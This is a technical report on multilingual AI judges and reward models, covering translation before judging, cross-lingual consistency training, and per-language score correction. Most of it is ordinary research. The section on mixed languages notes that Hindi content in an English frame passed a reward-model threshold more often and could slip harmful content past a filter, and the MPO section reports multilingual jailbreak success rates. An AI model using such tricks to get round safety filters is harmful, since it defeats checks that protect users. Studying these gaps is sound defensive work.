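### When translation pays

Let p be the judge's accuracy on English pairs and d its accuracy when it judges the other language directly. Let t be the share of pairs in which the deciding difference, whatever makes one reply better, survives translation. If the judge guesses on the rest, then

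accuracy after translation = t·p + (1 − t)·0.5

Translation pays when this exceeds d, which means

t > (d − 0.5) / (p − 0.5)

Suppose a judge is 88% accurate in English and 75% accurate in the other language, and picks at random when translation removes the difference that decides between two replies. Translating first improves its accuracy only if t, the share of deciding differences that survive translation, is above 0.25/0.38, or about 0.66. If 80% survive, accuracy rises to 80.4%. If only half survive, it falls to 69%.

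The next table applies the formula to real judges. The Llama figures come from Hong and colleagues, the GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek figures from Yin, and the mR3 figures from Anugraha and colleagues.

| Judge | English | Other language | Break-even t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B reward model (2024) | 90.0% | 70.2% (Chinese) | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (2026 test) | 78.8% | 72.8% (Chinese) | 0.79 |
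| DeepSeek (2026 test) | 90.5% | 87.8% (Chinese) | 0.93 |
| mR3 14B (2025) | 90.8% | 89.2% (23 languages) | 0.96 |

As judges get better at assessing replies in other languages directly, translation into English has less room to improve their judgments and must be more faithful to avoid making them worse. Even a perfect translator would raise mR3's score by only 1.6 points. Translation therefore suits weak judges, and languages in which even strong judges do badly.

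The formula leaves out one way translation can lower accuracy. A translator can reverse the difference between two replies as well as erase it, for example by getting a number wrong in the better one. The judge in the first example would then pick the right reply only 12% of the time. If this happened in 5% of pairs, accuracy would fall by another 1.9 points.

Translation quality matters too. Gureja and colleagues translated their English test into other languages with both Google Translate and NLLB 3.3B, an open translation model. Judges scored 1 to 3 points higher on the Google version, which the team considers better. If translation into English has a similar effect, a 2-point difference corresponds to a change in t of about 0.05 for a judge with 88% accuracy.

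However, a test like this can't fairly measure how well translating replies before judging them works. Its Hindi replies were translated from English, so translating them back should recover much of the original text. A fairer test would compare direct and translated judging on replies that models or people wrote in Hindi.

### What survives translation

Translation usually preserves facts and logic, so a wrong date or a faulty step in a proof is still wrong in English. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) tested collections of English posts translated into Polish. A language model checked about 200 posts from each collection and found no problems in 94.6% of them. The minor losses included softened tone and inconsistent slang, and three of the five lowest-scoring collections contained a lot of dialect that the translator had to paraphrase.

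Differences in the language itself tend to disappear:

- **Politeness.** The German questions "Kannst du mir helfen?" and "Können Sie mir helfen?" both become "Can you help me?", although only the second suits a bank writing to a customer.
- **Fluency.** A good translator produces smooth English from clumsy Swahili, which hides the clumsiness.
- **Wordplay and dialect.** A rhyme rarely survives, and a reply in the wrong dialect comes out in standard English.
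- **Wrong-language replies.** If a user writes in Hindi and the policy answers in English, the judge sees an English answer to an English question.

Translationese is especially hard to catch this way, because it can sound natural once translated back into English. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026), an Estonian annotator gave a customer-service dialogue 1 out of 3 for fluency. The agent had introduced himself as "Harald siin", which the annotator called too literal a translation. In English it becomes "Harald here", which a support agent might well say when answering the phone.

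Translation also removes clues about where the user lives. Tipping questions from Mexico and Spain can become the same English sentence, and the judge will probably apply American customs to both.

Translation is safest for reasoning tasks, but these also have the least to gain from it. For the ten best judges tested by Gureja and colleagues, accuracy outside English fell by an average of 2.3 points on reasoning, compared with about 6 on ordinary chat and on safety. Chat has more room for improvement, but tone and phrasing often decide which reply is better, and translation can change both. A developer could judge facts on the translation, and language and tone on the original.

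### Evidence from toxicity detection

Translating first has worked best for detecting abusive text. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, used human-written, human-labeled texts in 17 languages. Llama 3.1 8B decided whether each text was toxic, reading either the original or its own English translation. In 6 of 7 low-resource languages, it was more accurate on the translation. A model can therefore judge texts more accurately in English even when it knows the original language well enough to translate them itself.

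Replacing the judge with toxic-bert, a small classifier trained on labeled English comments, worked even better in 6 of the 7 low-resource languages. Once a text is in English, a developer can use any English tool, including ones far cheaper to run than a language model.

Other figures in the study cast doubt on the low-resource results. The study reports each classifier's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a random toxic text higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. In six of the seven languages with the least web text (Hindi, Hebrew, Tamil, Malayalam, Telugu and Kannada), even the best classifier scored below 0.5, with or without translation. The labels in these datasets may not match what the classifiers count as toxic. If the labels are reversed, the method that appears better is actually worse. Translation's advantage is clearer in Amharic, the seventh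 language, where the best pipeline using translation reached 0.99, compared with 0.88 for the best classifier trained on Amharic.

The benefit of translation for classifiers grew with translation quality and the amount of text available in a language, while the advantage for the language-model judge was clearest in low-resource languages. Both patterns are consistent with the break-even formula, because scarce text lowers a judge's direct accuracy, which makes translation easier to justify, but also makes the translation worse.

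### English instructions with the original reply

Anugraha and colleagues compared three ways of prompting a judge and left the reply in its original language each time. Judges did best when the instructions, rubrics and reasoning were all in English. They did slightly worse when the instructions and rubrics were in the reply's language but the reasoning was in English, and worst when the reasoning was in the reply's language too.

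Training on multilingual judgments improved all three and helped the last one most. After training, judges working entirely in the reply's language beat the untrained models working in English, so the advantage of English depends partly on how a judge was trained.

Reasoning in the local language also lets local people check it. When native speakers rated such reasoning from 1 to 3, mR3 14B averaged 2.78 for factual accuracy and 2.67 for logic, while the model it was built on scored about 2.06 on both. Several of these speakers preferred reasoning in their own language to reasoning in English.

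Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) found in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* that the best language for instructions also depends on the judge. They tested nine prompting strategies with four open models in 27 languages and collected over a million scores from 1 to 5. Most of the texts were human-written references, so a good judge should have scored them highly. Compared with a plain English prompt, instructions in the text's language raised Gemma 3 27B's average score by 0.83 but lowered Aya Expanse 32B's by 0.32. In Yoruba, Aya's average fell by 2.16. Poor translations of the instructions may explain some of this, because native speakers checked the translations in only some languages.

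The team also compared the judges' scores with human ratings of machine translations involving 11 African languages. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 would mean that the judge and the humans ranked the translations identically.

| Judge | English instructions, original text | Instructions in the text's language | Judge translates into English first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
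| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

For all four judges, translating replies into English first produced less accurate scores than using English instructions with the original text. Translation did make scores slightly more consistent across languages.

This is a harsh test of translation, because a translation's quality depends partly on its fluency and terminology. It also doesn't test the full pipeline, because Mehrabi and colleagues used a single prompt to tell the judge to translate "mentally" and then grade its English understanding, with the original text still in view. A separate translator might do better.

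### Scoring with an English-aligned model's own probabilities

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, put the prompt in English but leave the reply untranslated. They use no separate judge. When a developer tunes a model directly on preference pairs, the change in its probabilities works as a reward: the tuning has made preferred kinds of reply more likely than they were before. For a reply y in another language, the reward is

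R = β · log [π(y | x′) / π_ref(y | x′)] − α·|y|

Here π is the model after tuning on English preferences, and π_ref is the same model before that tuning. The prompt x′ is the English version of the user's prompt, preceded by an instruction to answer only in the reply's language. The constant β sets the scale, |y| is the reply's length, and α sets a penalty for length.

Suppose tuning raises a Spanish reply's log-probability from −230 to −200. With β = 0.1 and no length penalty, its reward is 0.1 × 30 = 3. A second reply rises from −190 to −180 and gets a reward of 1. The first reply gets the higher reward because tuning raised its probability more, even though the second reply is still more probable.

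Yang, Wu and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3 8B tuned on English preferences. The model wrote ten replies to each of 3,000 prompts in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French. The team then tuned it on preference pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to each prompt. After one round, its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, had risen by 3.2 points in Spanish and 5.5 in French, with the other languages in between. The average across the five languages rose from 12.3% to 16.5%, and then to 18.2% after a second round.

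In a separate experiment with lower-resource languages, two rounds raised the win rate from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili. These figures are not adjusted for length.

The team also tried two other ways of applying the same reward. One kept both prompt and reply in the original language, and the other scored an English translation of the reply against the English prompt. They compared each method with GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 pairs per language. Outside English, average agreement was 65% for the English prompt with the original reply, 56% with everything in the original language, and 47% with the translated reply. The pairs were the highest and lowest picks of the method that used the English prompt with the original reply, which may have favored it. But training on the translated-reply scores made the model worse in all four languages other than English.

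This contrasts sharply with the toxicity results. An insult usually remains an insult when translated into English, but ranking two replies by the same model to the same prompt can depend on small differences. A reward computed from probabilities also depends on exact wording, so the translator's word choices may affect it more than they would affect a judge reading for content.

English standards still apply when the reply is left untranslated. The reward measures how closely a reply resembles what English preference training encouraged, including its length, structure and tone. Length is the clearest case. After one round, replies were 46% longer without the length penalty and 19% longer with it. The added instruction specifies a language but not a place, so a Japanese reply that gives the American answer to the tipping question could still win. Yang and colleagues leave cultural alignment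 to future work.

### Extra calls, delay and refusals

Developers can translate a fixed set of prompts once, before training starts, but they have to translate the policy's new replies throughout training. With 10,000 prompts, eight replies to each and 700 tokens per reply, one pass through the data means translating 56 million tokens. A translator has to generate the whole reply again, while a reward model only has to read it, so translation can easily take more compute than judging. The extra compute is relatively smaller when an AI judge already writes long explanations.

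Judging also can't start until the translation is finished. At 100 tokens per second, a 700-token reply takes seven seconds to translate. Translating replies in parallel shortens the total wait but doesn't reduce the computation. Implicit cross-lingual rewarding avoids translation because it only requires running two models over each reply.

The translation model may also refuse to translate toxic text, as the ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B sometimes did in *Translate, then Detect*. Fine-tuning it on translation examples reduced refusals in every language and improved toxicity detection in 11 of 17 languages, most of them well-resourced. However, fine-tuning could reduce accuracy in low-resource languages.

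Refusals by the translator are particularly dangerous when the judge scores safety. If the translator answers a harmful reply with "I can't help with that", the judge may take this for the policy's refusal and give it a high score. The pipeline therefore has to detect refusals before judging, but detectors make mistakes. When annotators checked a sample of the refusals that the team's detector had flagged in Levantine Arabic, only 40% were real.

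## Training a judge to give the same verdict in every language

A developer can translate a set of preference pairs once and train the judge until it gives each pair the same verdict in both languages. The judge can then evaluate Swahili replies directly, whereas a developer who translates replies before judging has to keep translating for as long as the policy trains.

### A penalty for disagreement

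In language k, a reward model's margin on a pair is its score for the preferred reply minus its score for the rejected one:

mₖ = r(xₖ, y⁺ₖ) − r(xₖ, y⁻ₖ)

The ordinary preference loss pushes every margin up. A consistency penalty adds a cost when the same pair has different margins in languages a and b:

loss = −log σ(m_a) − log σ(m_b) + γ(m_a − m_b)²

The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model scores two English replies 3 and 1, and their Hindi translations 1.5 and 2. The margins are 2 and −0.5, a difference of 2.5, so with γ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × 2.5², or about 0.63. If the Hindi scores were 3.5 and 1.5, both margins would be 2 and the penalty would be zero, even though each Hindi score is half a point higher than the English one.

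A stricter penalty would compare the scores themselves. Let d⁺ be the gap between the two language versions of the preferred reply, and d⁻ the same gap for the rejected reply. Then

(d⁺)² + (d⁻)² = ½(d⁺ − d⁻)² + ½(d⁺ + d⁻)²

Since d⁺ − d⁻ equals m_a − m_b, comparing raw scores penalizes differences in margin and also any shift that the two replies share (the score offset). But translation can make both replies clumsier, in which case the judge should score both lower. A raw-score penalty would teach it to overlook clumsy Hindi. Comparing margins avoids this but leaves the offset in place, which matters to developers who rank replies across languages or apply a fixed threshold.

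The penalty requires the prompt and both replies in both languages. It doesn't require a label for the better reply, because (m_a − m_b)² is the same whichever reply is better, so a developer can also use ungraded pairs. The translation must preserve how much better one reply is than the other, which rules out pairs where the verdict depends on politeness, wordplay or dialect.

The model can shrink the penalty by lowering its English margin as easily as by raising its Hindi one. A developer who trusts the English verdicts can instead treat the English margin as a fixed target for the Hindi one. The model could also reduce the penalty to zero by giving every reply the same score, and only the preference loss prevents this.

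No published study appears to have trained a judge with this penalty across languages. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), which has a related aim, reports that ordinary reward models trained on English preferences ranked only 57% to 68% of pairs correctly after machine translation into Korean, Thai and Chinese.

### What happened with paraphrases

The closest test of the penalty is in English, with paraphrases in place of translations. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained a reward model on replies that people had scored. For each reply y with human score s, a language model wrote a paraphrase ỹ, and the training loss was

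(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

with α = 10. This compares raw scores, which is reasonable when both versions are in the same language.

The team then altered RewardBench in 28 ways that shouldn't change which reply is better, such as adding typos, spaces around punctuation or irrelevant text. The table gives accuracy before and after these changes. The middle column is for a model trained on the same paraphrases, but with them added as ordinary examples and without the penalty.

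| Category | Ordinary training | Paraphrases as extra data | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty roughly halved the drop in both chat categories, reducing it more than the extra data alone did. This matters for multilingual judges because training on translated pairs without a penalty is equivalent to adding only the extra data (the middle column).

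But the drop was smaller partly because the penalized model was less accurate before the changes. In hard chat, this accounted for more than half of the roughly 8-point reduction in the drop. In safety, the penalized model was also less accurate than the ordinary one after the changes. The penalty barely helped with some of the changes used in training. In hard chat, paraphrasing alone lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 6.6 points and the penalized model's by 6.4.

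Optimizing against the penalized model still gave better results. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 replies, and separately to choose replies for fine-tuning. In every setting, an AI judge preferred the penalized model's results more often than the ordinary model's, in up to 59% of comparisons.

### Showing the judge its own disagreements

If a judge accepts an answer in Turkish and rejects the same answer in Chinese, one verdict is wrong, and the reasons the judge gives may show which. *When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) builds on this idea with a method that needs no human labels and changes only the judge's prompt, not its weights.

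A round works as follows:

1. The judge translates the item into other languages.
2. It judges each version separately, giving a yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer is correct, and a reason.
3. A program calculates the share of language pairs with matching verdicts. With four versions, a three-to-one split gives 3 matching pairs out of 6, or 0.5.
4. If the share is below 0.8, the verdicts and reasons go into the prompt and the judge decides again, for up to three rounds.

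With four versions, only a unanimous verdict reaches 0.8. In one example, the premise is that a secretary put a caller on hold, and the proposed effect is that the caller waited on the line. The judge rejected this effect in Chinese, reasoning that the secretary had transferred the call, but accepted it in Turkish. When given the Turkish reason, it also accepted the Chinese version.

The main tests used Qwen 2.5 7B as the judge. Half the answers it judged were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table includes a control in which the judge reconsidered without seeing other languages.

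| Test | One verdict | Reconsiders alone | Sees other languages | Kappa, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wino-X (what a pronoun refers to) | 67.0% | 68.8% | 72.9% | 0.22, 0.39 |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 74.5% | 75.6% | 78.8% | 0.24, 0.32 |
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 58.6% | 60.7% | 63.4% | 0.40, 0.45 |
| MMLU-ProX (knowledge) | 56.2% | 58.5% | 60.3% | 0.55, 0.57 |
| Belebele (reading) | 62.5% | 63.5% | 63.9% | 0.20, 0.22 |
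| Wino-X translations | 49.0% | 49.0% | 50.4% | 0.26, 0.32 |

Using other languages helps more than a second look alone, though the difference on Belebele is tiny. The 6-point gain on Wino-X is also less certain than it looks, because it amounts to about 20 of 336 verdicts (84 sentences in each of four languages). On translations, the judge's verdicts became more consistent, but their accuracy stayed at chance.

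Stronger judges also improved on XStoryCloze, GPT-4.1 from 94.6% to 96.9% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 92.5% to 95.2%. Fu and Lu broke down results by language resources only for Qwen on XCOPA. Qwen improved in all 11 languages, and it improved more in low- and mid-resource languages such as Quechua and Swahili than in Italian and Chinese.

Fu and Liu measured agreement with kappa, but their values are hard to reconcile with the accuracies. If GPT-4.1 judges 94.6% of a balanced set correctly, its verdicts in two languages must match at least 89% of the time, which implies a kappa of about 0.78 or more. The reported kappa is 0.29. Perhaps they compared whether each verdict was correct, not the verdicts themselves. The changes in kappa are therefore more informative than its absolute values.

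Using this method to train a judge is only a suggestion so far. Fu and Lu propose fine-tuning a judge on the revised verdicts, or on pairs that contrast a revised verdict with the original. The quality of these labels depends on how often a revision corrects a mistake. Where the languages clearly disagreed, the judge changed about 18% of its verdicts, and 12% to 14% of verdicts went from wrong to right. If both figures are shares of all verdicts, a quarter to a third of the changes introduced new mistakes, and a judge trained on the revised verdicts would learn those mistakes too.

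One published example suggests how this can happen. The premise is that a candle's flame has gone out, and the proposed effect is "I blew on the wick". In Vietnamese, the judge objected that blowing is a cause, not an effect. The objection was sound, but the judge dropped it after reading an Italian verdict, and the change counts as a correction under the answer key.

### Methods that train the policy to agree

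Researchers have gone further with policies than with judges. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, introduced direct consistency optimization (DCO), which trains a model to rank possible answers the same way in two languages. Let ρ be the original model, and let x′ and y′ be the translations of prompt x and answer y. With perfect translation, the training target is

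π*(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) · ρ(y′ | x′)^β

Each language has its own β, which sets how far that language moves toward the other. The ranking becomes identical in both languages if the two β values multiply to 1.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% in English and 40% in Swahili, and gives the rest to one wrong answer. If β is 1 for both languages, the products are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for the right answer and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the wrong one, so the right answer gets 73% in both languages. If β is 0.1 for English and 10 for Swahili, the right answer stays at 79% in English and rises to almost 100% in Swahili.

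Liu and colleagues tested nine models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on three question-answering datasets covering 26 languages. When they paired English with one other language at a time on a translated knowledge test, consistency rose by 5 to 13 points and accuracy outside English by 0.5 to 8.5 points. The training didn't require knowing the correct answers. It probably works because models tend to be less certain when they're wrong, so both languages usually end up with the answer the model was more confident in. Judges may behave similarly, since Son and colleagues found that scores drift toward the middle in languages with little training data.

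A separate test with English and Swahili shows why the direction matters.

| Which language moves | English accuracy | Swahili accuracy | Consistency (49.4 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | −4.8 | +2.3 | 59.2 |
| Mostly English | −11.7 | +0.2 | 59.5 |
| Mostly Swahili | about the same | +4.2 | 56.6 |

The setting with the highest consistency did the most damage. A developer who chose among these by consistency alone would pick the worst one.

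Multilingual reward gap optimization (MPO), from Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, is closer still to the margin penalty. Its "reward gap" is the policy's average log-probability per token for a safe reply minus the same average for an unsafe one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 1.58 in English, where 9% of harmful requests succeeded, and 0.05 in Swahili, where 57% did. MPO trains the policy to reduce

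(β · gap in the target language − gap in English)²

A frozen copy of the original model supplies the English gap, and another term keeps the policy's internal representations of English close to what they were. Training on 100 preference pairs translated into six languages reduced average attack success on a multilingual safety test from 31.9% to 6.0%. The best of nine other methods, trained on the same pairs, reduced it to 11.5%.

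The result again depended on the choice of target. When Zhao and colleagues matched the other languages to the Bengali gap instead, attack success rose to 58.2%, and even in English it rose from 14.6% to 35.6%.

Reinforcement learning can also reward agreement across languages. In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026) had a model translate 1,000 English mathematics problems and solve them in every language. Answers earned more reward the more common they were across all the languages. Average accuracy on a multilingual test rose by 21.7 points for Qwen 2.5 14B, but the 7B model lost 2 points in Swahili.

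These methods make a policy's answers consistent across languages, but they do not repair the judge. Further training with an inconsistent judge may make the policy's answers inconsistent again. Where a tuned model's own probabilities serve as the reward, as in the method of Yang and colleagues, training those probabilities to agree across languages would also change the reward. Nobody appears to have tested whether the change would improve it.

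### When the English verdict is wrong elsewhere

Suppose a judge chooses the better of two replies 90% of the time in English and 70% of the time in another language. Training makes it copy its English verdict exactly. If a share c of the pairs have the opposite right answer locally, like the tipping question, the English verdict is right on only 10% of those. With p for accuracy in English, accuracy in the other language becomes

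p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = 0.9 − 0.8c

With no such pairs, copying raises accuracy by the full 20 points, from 70% to 90%. If they make up a tenth of the total, accuracy is 82%, a gain of 12 points. If they make up a quarter, accuracy stays at 70% and copying gains nothing.

At that break-even point, the judge's average accuracy is the same as before training, but its errors fall on different pairs. Before training, it was wrong on 30% of pairs of every kind; afterward, it is wrong on 10% of the universal pairs and 90% of the culture-dependent ones.

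If d is the judge's accuracy in the other language, copying no longer improves accuracy there once c reaches (p − d) / (2p − 1). The next table applies this formula to judges from earlier in the report.

| Judge | English | Other language | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B reward model (2024) | 90.0% | 70.2% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (2026 test) | 78.8% | 72.8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek (2026 test) | 90.5% | 87.8% | 3% |
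| mR3 14B (2025) | 90.8% | 89.2% | 2% |

For comparison, about 3% of the Arabic examples in the collection Guo and colleagues searched were about culture, and not all of those would reverse the verdict. Copying the English verdict could therefore help a weak judge a lot but would barely help a strong one.

The example assumes that the judge is as accurate on culture-dependent pairs as on others. If it already applies American customs in the other language and is right on only 40% of those pairs, copying loses fewer correct verdicts, and the break-even share rises from 25% to 40%.

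Consistency can also rise without the answers getting better. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, report a case in which a method that adjusts activations raised Aya Expanse 8B's consistency by 26.5 points but cut its accuracy by 27.2. The model had begun choosing the same option letter for almost every question, which left its accuracy at about 25%, the level of chance. Fu and Lu saw a milder version, with accuracy peaking after three rounds while consistency kept rising. A developer needs to track accuracy in each language as well as agreement across languages, using local labels for the cultural questions.

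### Leaving cultural questions out

Researchers disagree about whether consistency training erases local knowledge in practice. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) applied four methods to Gemma 3 12B in six languages and measured the effect on universal knowledge and on everyday local questions. The local questions left out country names, so the language was the only clue to the place. All four methods improved average accuracy on universal questions and lowered it on local ones. The method that trains a model to prefer replies in the prompt's language raised universal accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered local accuracy by 3.4. As training went on, the models also chose American or British answers to non-English questions more often.

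Qi and colleagues found less harm. After training Qwen 2.5 7B with DCO on factual questions, they tested it on questions whose right answers differ between English and Chinese. Its accuracy in Chinese rose from 56.0% to 56.5%. When models wrote open-ended answers about local life, most scores outside English changed by less than a point, but Gemma 3 4B lost 4.3 points after training on commonsense questions.

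The training data may explain the conflict. Three of the four methods Han and colleagues tested used English conversations translated into the other languages, which could carry English habits into every topic. Qi and colleagues trained on closed questions with one right answer, and the resulting consistency hardly spread to tasks with a different answer format. This limited spread would protect local answers, but it would also limit the benefit of the training.

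This risk may be greater for a judge than it was for these policies, because a judge's output has the same format whether the pair is about algebra or funerals. Training it to give consistent verdicts on algebra could therefore more easily make its verdicts on funerals consistent too. This is a guess until someone trains a judge this way and tests it on both subjects.

The simplest exemption is to apply the penalty only to pairs with universal answers, such as mathematics, code and general facts, and to train on local labels for the rest. If a collection mixes the two kinds, a classifier has to separate them. Suppose a quarter of pairs are culture-dependent, and the classifier catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. If the judge from the example keeps its own 70% accuracy on flagged pairs and copies the English verdict on the rest, its overall accuracy is 80.5%. That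 is a gain of 10.5 points, about half of the 20 that copying would give if every answer were universal.

Qi and colleagues found that a linear probe on either word vectors or the model's activations could separate the two kinds of question. They caution that differences in wording may explain this. Their dataset also has only 125 questions per language pair, and with thousands of activations per question, a probe can separate almost any two groups it is fitted to. The relevant measure is therefore its accuracy on new questions about unfamiliar topics.

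Han and colleagues tried to recover the lost local answers after training by shifting the model's activations toward English at layer 20 of 48 and toward local answers at layer 28. This improved both kinds of knowledge but didn't fully restore the local answers in the most strongly aligned models.

A developer can also remove the conflict from the data by naming the place in every version of the prompt. If the English and Japanese prompts both ask about tipping in Tokyo, the right answer in both languages is not to tip. The penalty then teaches the judge to apply Japanese custom even when it reads English.

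## Correcting scores for language and for traces of translation

A developer can also leave the judge unchanged and correct its scores afterward. If a judge scores Hindi half a point too high, subtracting half a point from every Hindi score removes the bias. This requires no preference labels or access to the judge's weights, but the developer has to know how far off the judge's scores are in each language.

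### Which languages score too high

Zhou and colleagues measured these offsets by giving eight judges from 2024 and 2025 the same replies in 23 languages. Four AI judges, grading from 1 to 5, averaged 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. Four reward models scored English lowest and Greek highest. In general, the less text a language has on the web, the higher its scores. Two newer judges showed the same pattern. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages was about 0.6 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.7 to 1.3 points for Qwen3 32B. An earlier study, *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (2023), found that an AI judge gave high scores where native speakers disagreed or scored lower.

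Zhou and colleagues then applied one threshold, set at the median score, to every language. Averaged over the reward models, the acceptance rates of the most and least favored languages differed by 20 percentage points in reasoning and 43 in hard chat. One model, Skywork Llama 8B, accepted 23% of the English replies in the safety test and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. It ranked pairs correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, so a test of accuracy alone would have shown little sign of the difference in acceptance rates.

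These scores all come from the rejected reply in each pair, so we can't tell from them alone whether a language gets a bonus or whether its scores drift toward the middle of the scale, as Son and colleagues found for languages with little training data.

The English text was also the only original text the judges scored. The other versions are M-RewardBench's machine translations, so the judges may have been giving higher scores to translated text as well as to particular languages.

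### Centering and scaling

Let mₖ and dₖ be the mean and standard deviation of a judge's scores in language k, and m and d the same figures for a reference language such as English. A score s in language k then becomes

corrected score = m + (s − mₖ) · d / dₖ

Centering shifts the scores so their averages match, and scaling stretches or shrinks them so their spreads match. A developer can center without scaling by leaving out d / dₖ.

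The means and spreads should come from parallel content (the same replies in every language). If they came from a policy's ordinary replies and the policy wrote worse Hindi than English, centering would raise the Hindi scores and hide the difference in quality. Parallel content also gives a more precise estimate. Given the variances Zhou and colleagues report, an offset estimated from 100 parallel replies has a standard error of about 4% of the spread of scores, compared with 10% for 100 unrelated replies.

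In this invented example, the judge scores four replies in English and Hindi. The English scores average 3 and are spread twice as widely as the Hindi scores, which average 3.5.

| Reply | English | Hindi | Hindi, centered | Hindi, centered and scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 5 |

With a threshold of 3, reply B fails in English but passes in Hindi, and centering fixes this. With a threshold of 4, centering does harm because it makes reply C fail in Hindi, although C passes in English. Scaling fixes both problems.

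Calibrating on bad replies alone can also push the scores of good replies too low. In the example, the bad replies A and B average 1.5 in English and 2.75 in Hindi, an apparent offset of 1.25. Subtracting that from every Hindi score would leave C at 2.75 and D at 3.25, far below their English scores of 4 and 5.

Zhou and colleagues found that centering without scaling reduced the average gap in acceptance rates from 33.4 to 11.6 percentage points. They appear to have estimated the offsets on the same replies they tested, so the reduction on new replies would probably be smaller. Part of the remaining gap exists because the spread of scores differed by language, with a standard deviation of 5.92 in English and 4.69 in Persian.

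They also estimated a separate offset for each category of task. For Skywork Llama 8B, the gap between Ukrainian and English on a standardized scale was 1.1 in reasoning but 2.9 in hard chat, so a single Ukrainian offset would correct reasoning too much and hard chat too little.

### Wrong rankings and mixed languages

Centering and scaling keep replies in the same order, so they can't repair a wrong ranking. Suppose the judge in the example had ranked B and C the wrong way round in Hindi, scoring B 4 and C 3. The full correction would turn these scores into 4 and 2, doubling the worse reply's lead. Scaling is therefore risky in a language where scores are close together because the judge can't tell good replies from bad ones.

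In Zhou and colleagues' data, 18.8% of the variance left after centering came from judges reacting differently to the same reply in different languages. Not all of these reactions change a ranking, but adjusting every score in a language by the same constant cannot remove them.

When text mixes languages, the developer also has to decide which language's correction to apply. Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content from the safety test inside an English frame, and a standard language detector labeled 44% of these prompts as English. Skywork Llama's median score was −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi, so the English threshold was much easier to pass. When they applied the English threshold to the mixed prompts, 75% passed instead of the intended 50%. A user could exploit this to get harmful content past a filter.

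### Whether uncertainty explains the offsets

Zhou and colleagues suspect that reward models score replies more leniently in languages where they are less certain what good text looks like. To test this, they measured how improbable each reply was under each reward model's base model by summing the negative log-probabilities of its tokens. Languages with higher totals tended to have higher scores, with a correlation of 0.81 for the reward models combined but only 0.35 to 0.67 for each model separately.

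These totals mostly reflect the number of tokens, and Hebrew breaks into more tokens than English. For one base model, the totals averaged 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, but the averages per token were almost the same, at 34.0 and 33.5. Both per-token averages are implausibly high, since guessing uniformly among Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would give about 12.

Better evidence comes from measures that don't depend on token probabilities. Zhou and colleagues sampled five judgments of each reply from each of two AI judges and measured how much the five disagreed. Languages with more disagreement had higher scores, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.68.

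Uncertainty leaves much of the variation in scores unexplained. In hard chat, the summed log-probabilities alone accounted for 1% of the variation in Skywork Llama's scores, while language alone accounted for 17%. Within a single language, the relationship between uncertainty and score could reverse. In hard chat, one reward model gave less expected replies higher scores in all 23 languages, while another gave them lower scores in all 23. A developer therefore can't replace the offset for each language with a general correction for uncertainty.

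### Comparing answers in two languages

An offset measured on single replies may shift scores in the wrong direction when a judge compares two replies. *Fairness or Fluency?* tested seven models on exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. One answer was in English and the other in one of 14 languages, and the prompt told the judge to ignore the language. The study measures preference for English as accuracy when the right answer is in English minus accuracy when it is in the other language. A judge that is right 85% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second has a preference of 15 points.

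When the question was in English, the judges mostly favored English answers. When it was in the other language, some judges, including Aya Expanse 32B, still favored English. But in Zhou and colleagues' test, where Aya graded one reply at a time, it scored Hindi about half a point higher than English. Differences between short exam answers and chatbot replies may explain part of the reversal. A developer should measure the offset in the format the judge will use.

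The study then tested whether judges simply favor text that is more fluent to them. It measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability. Judges tended to prefer the answer with lower perplexity, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Perplexity and language together explained more, especially for low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

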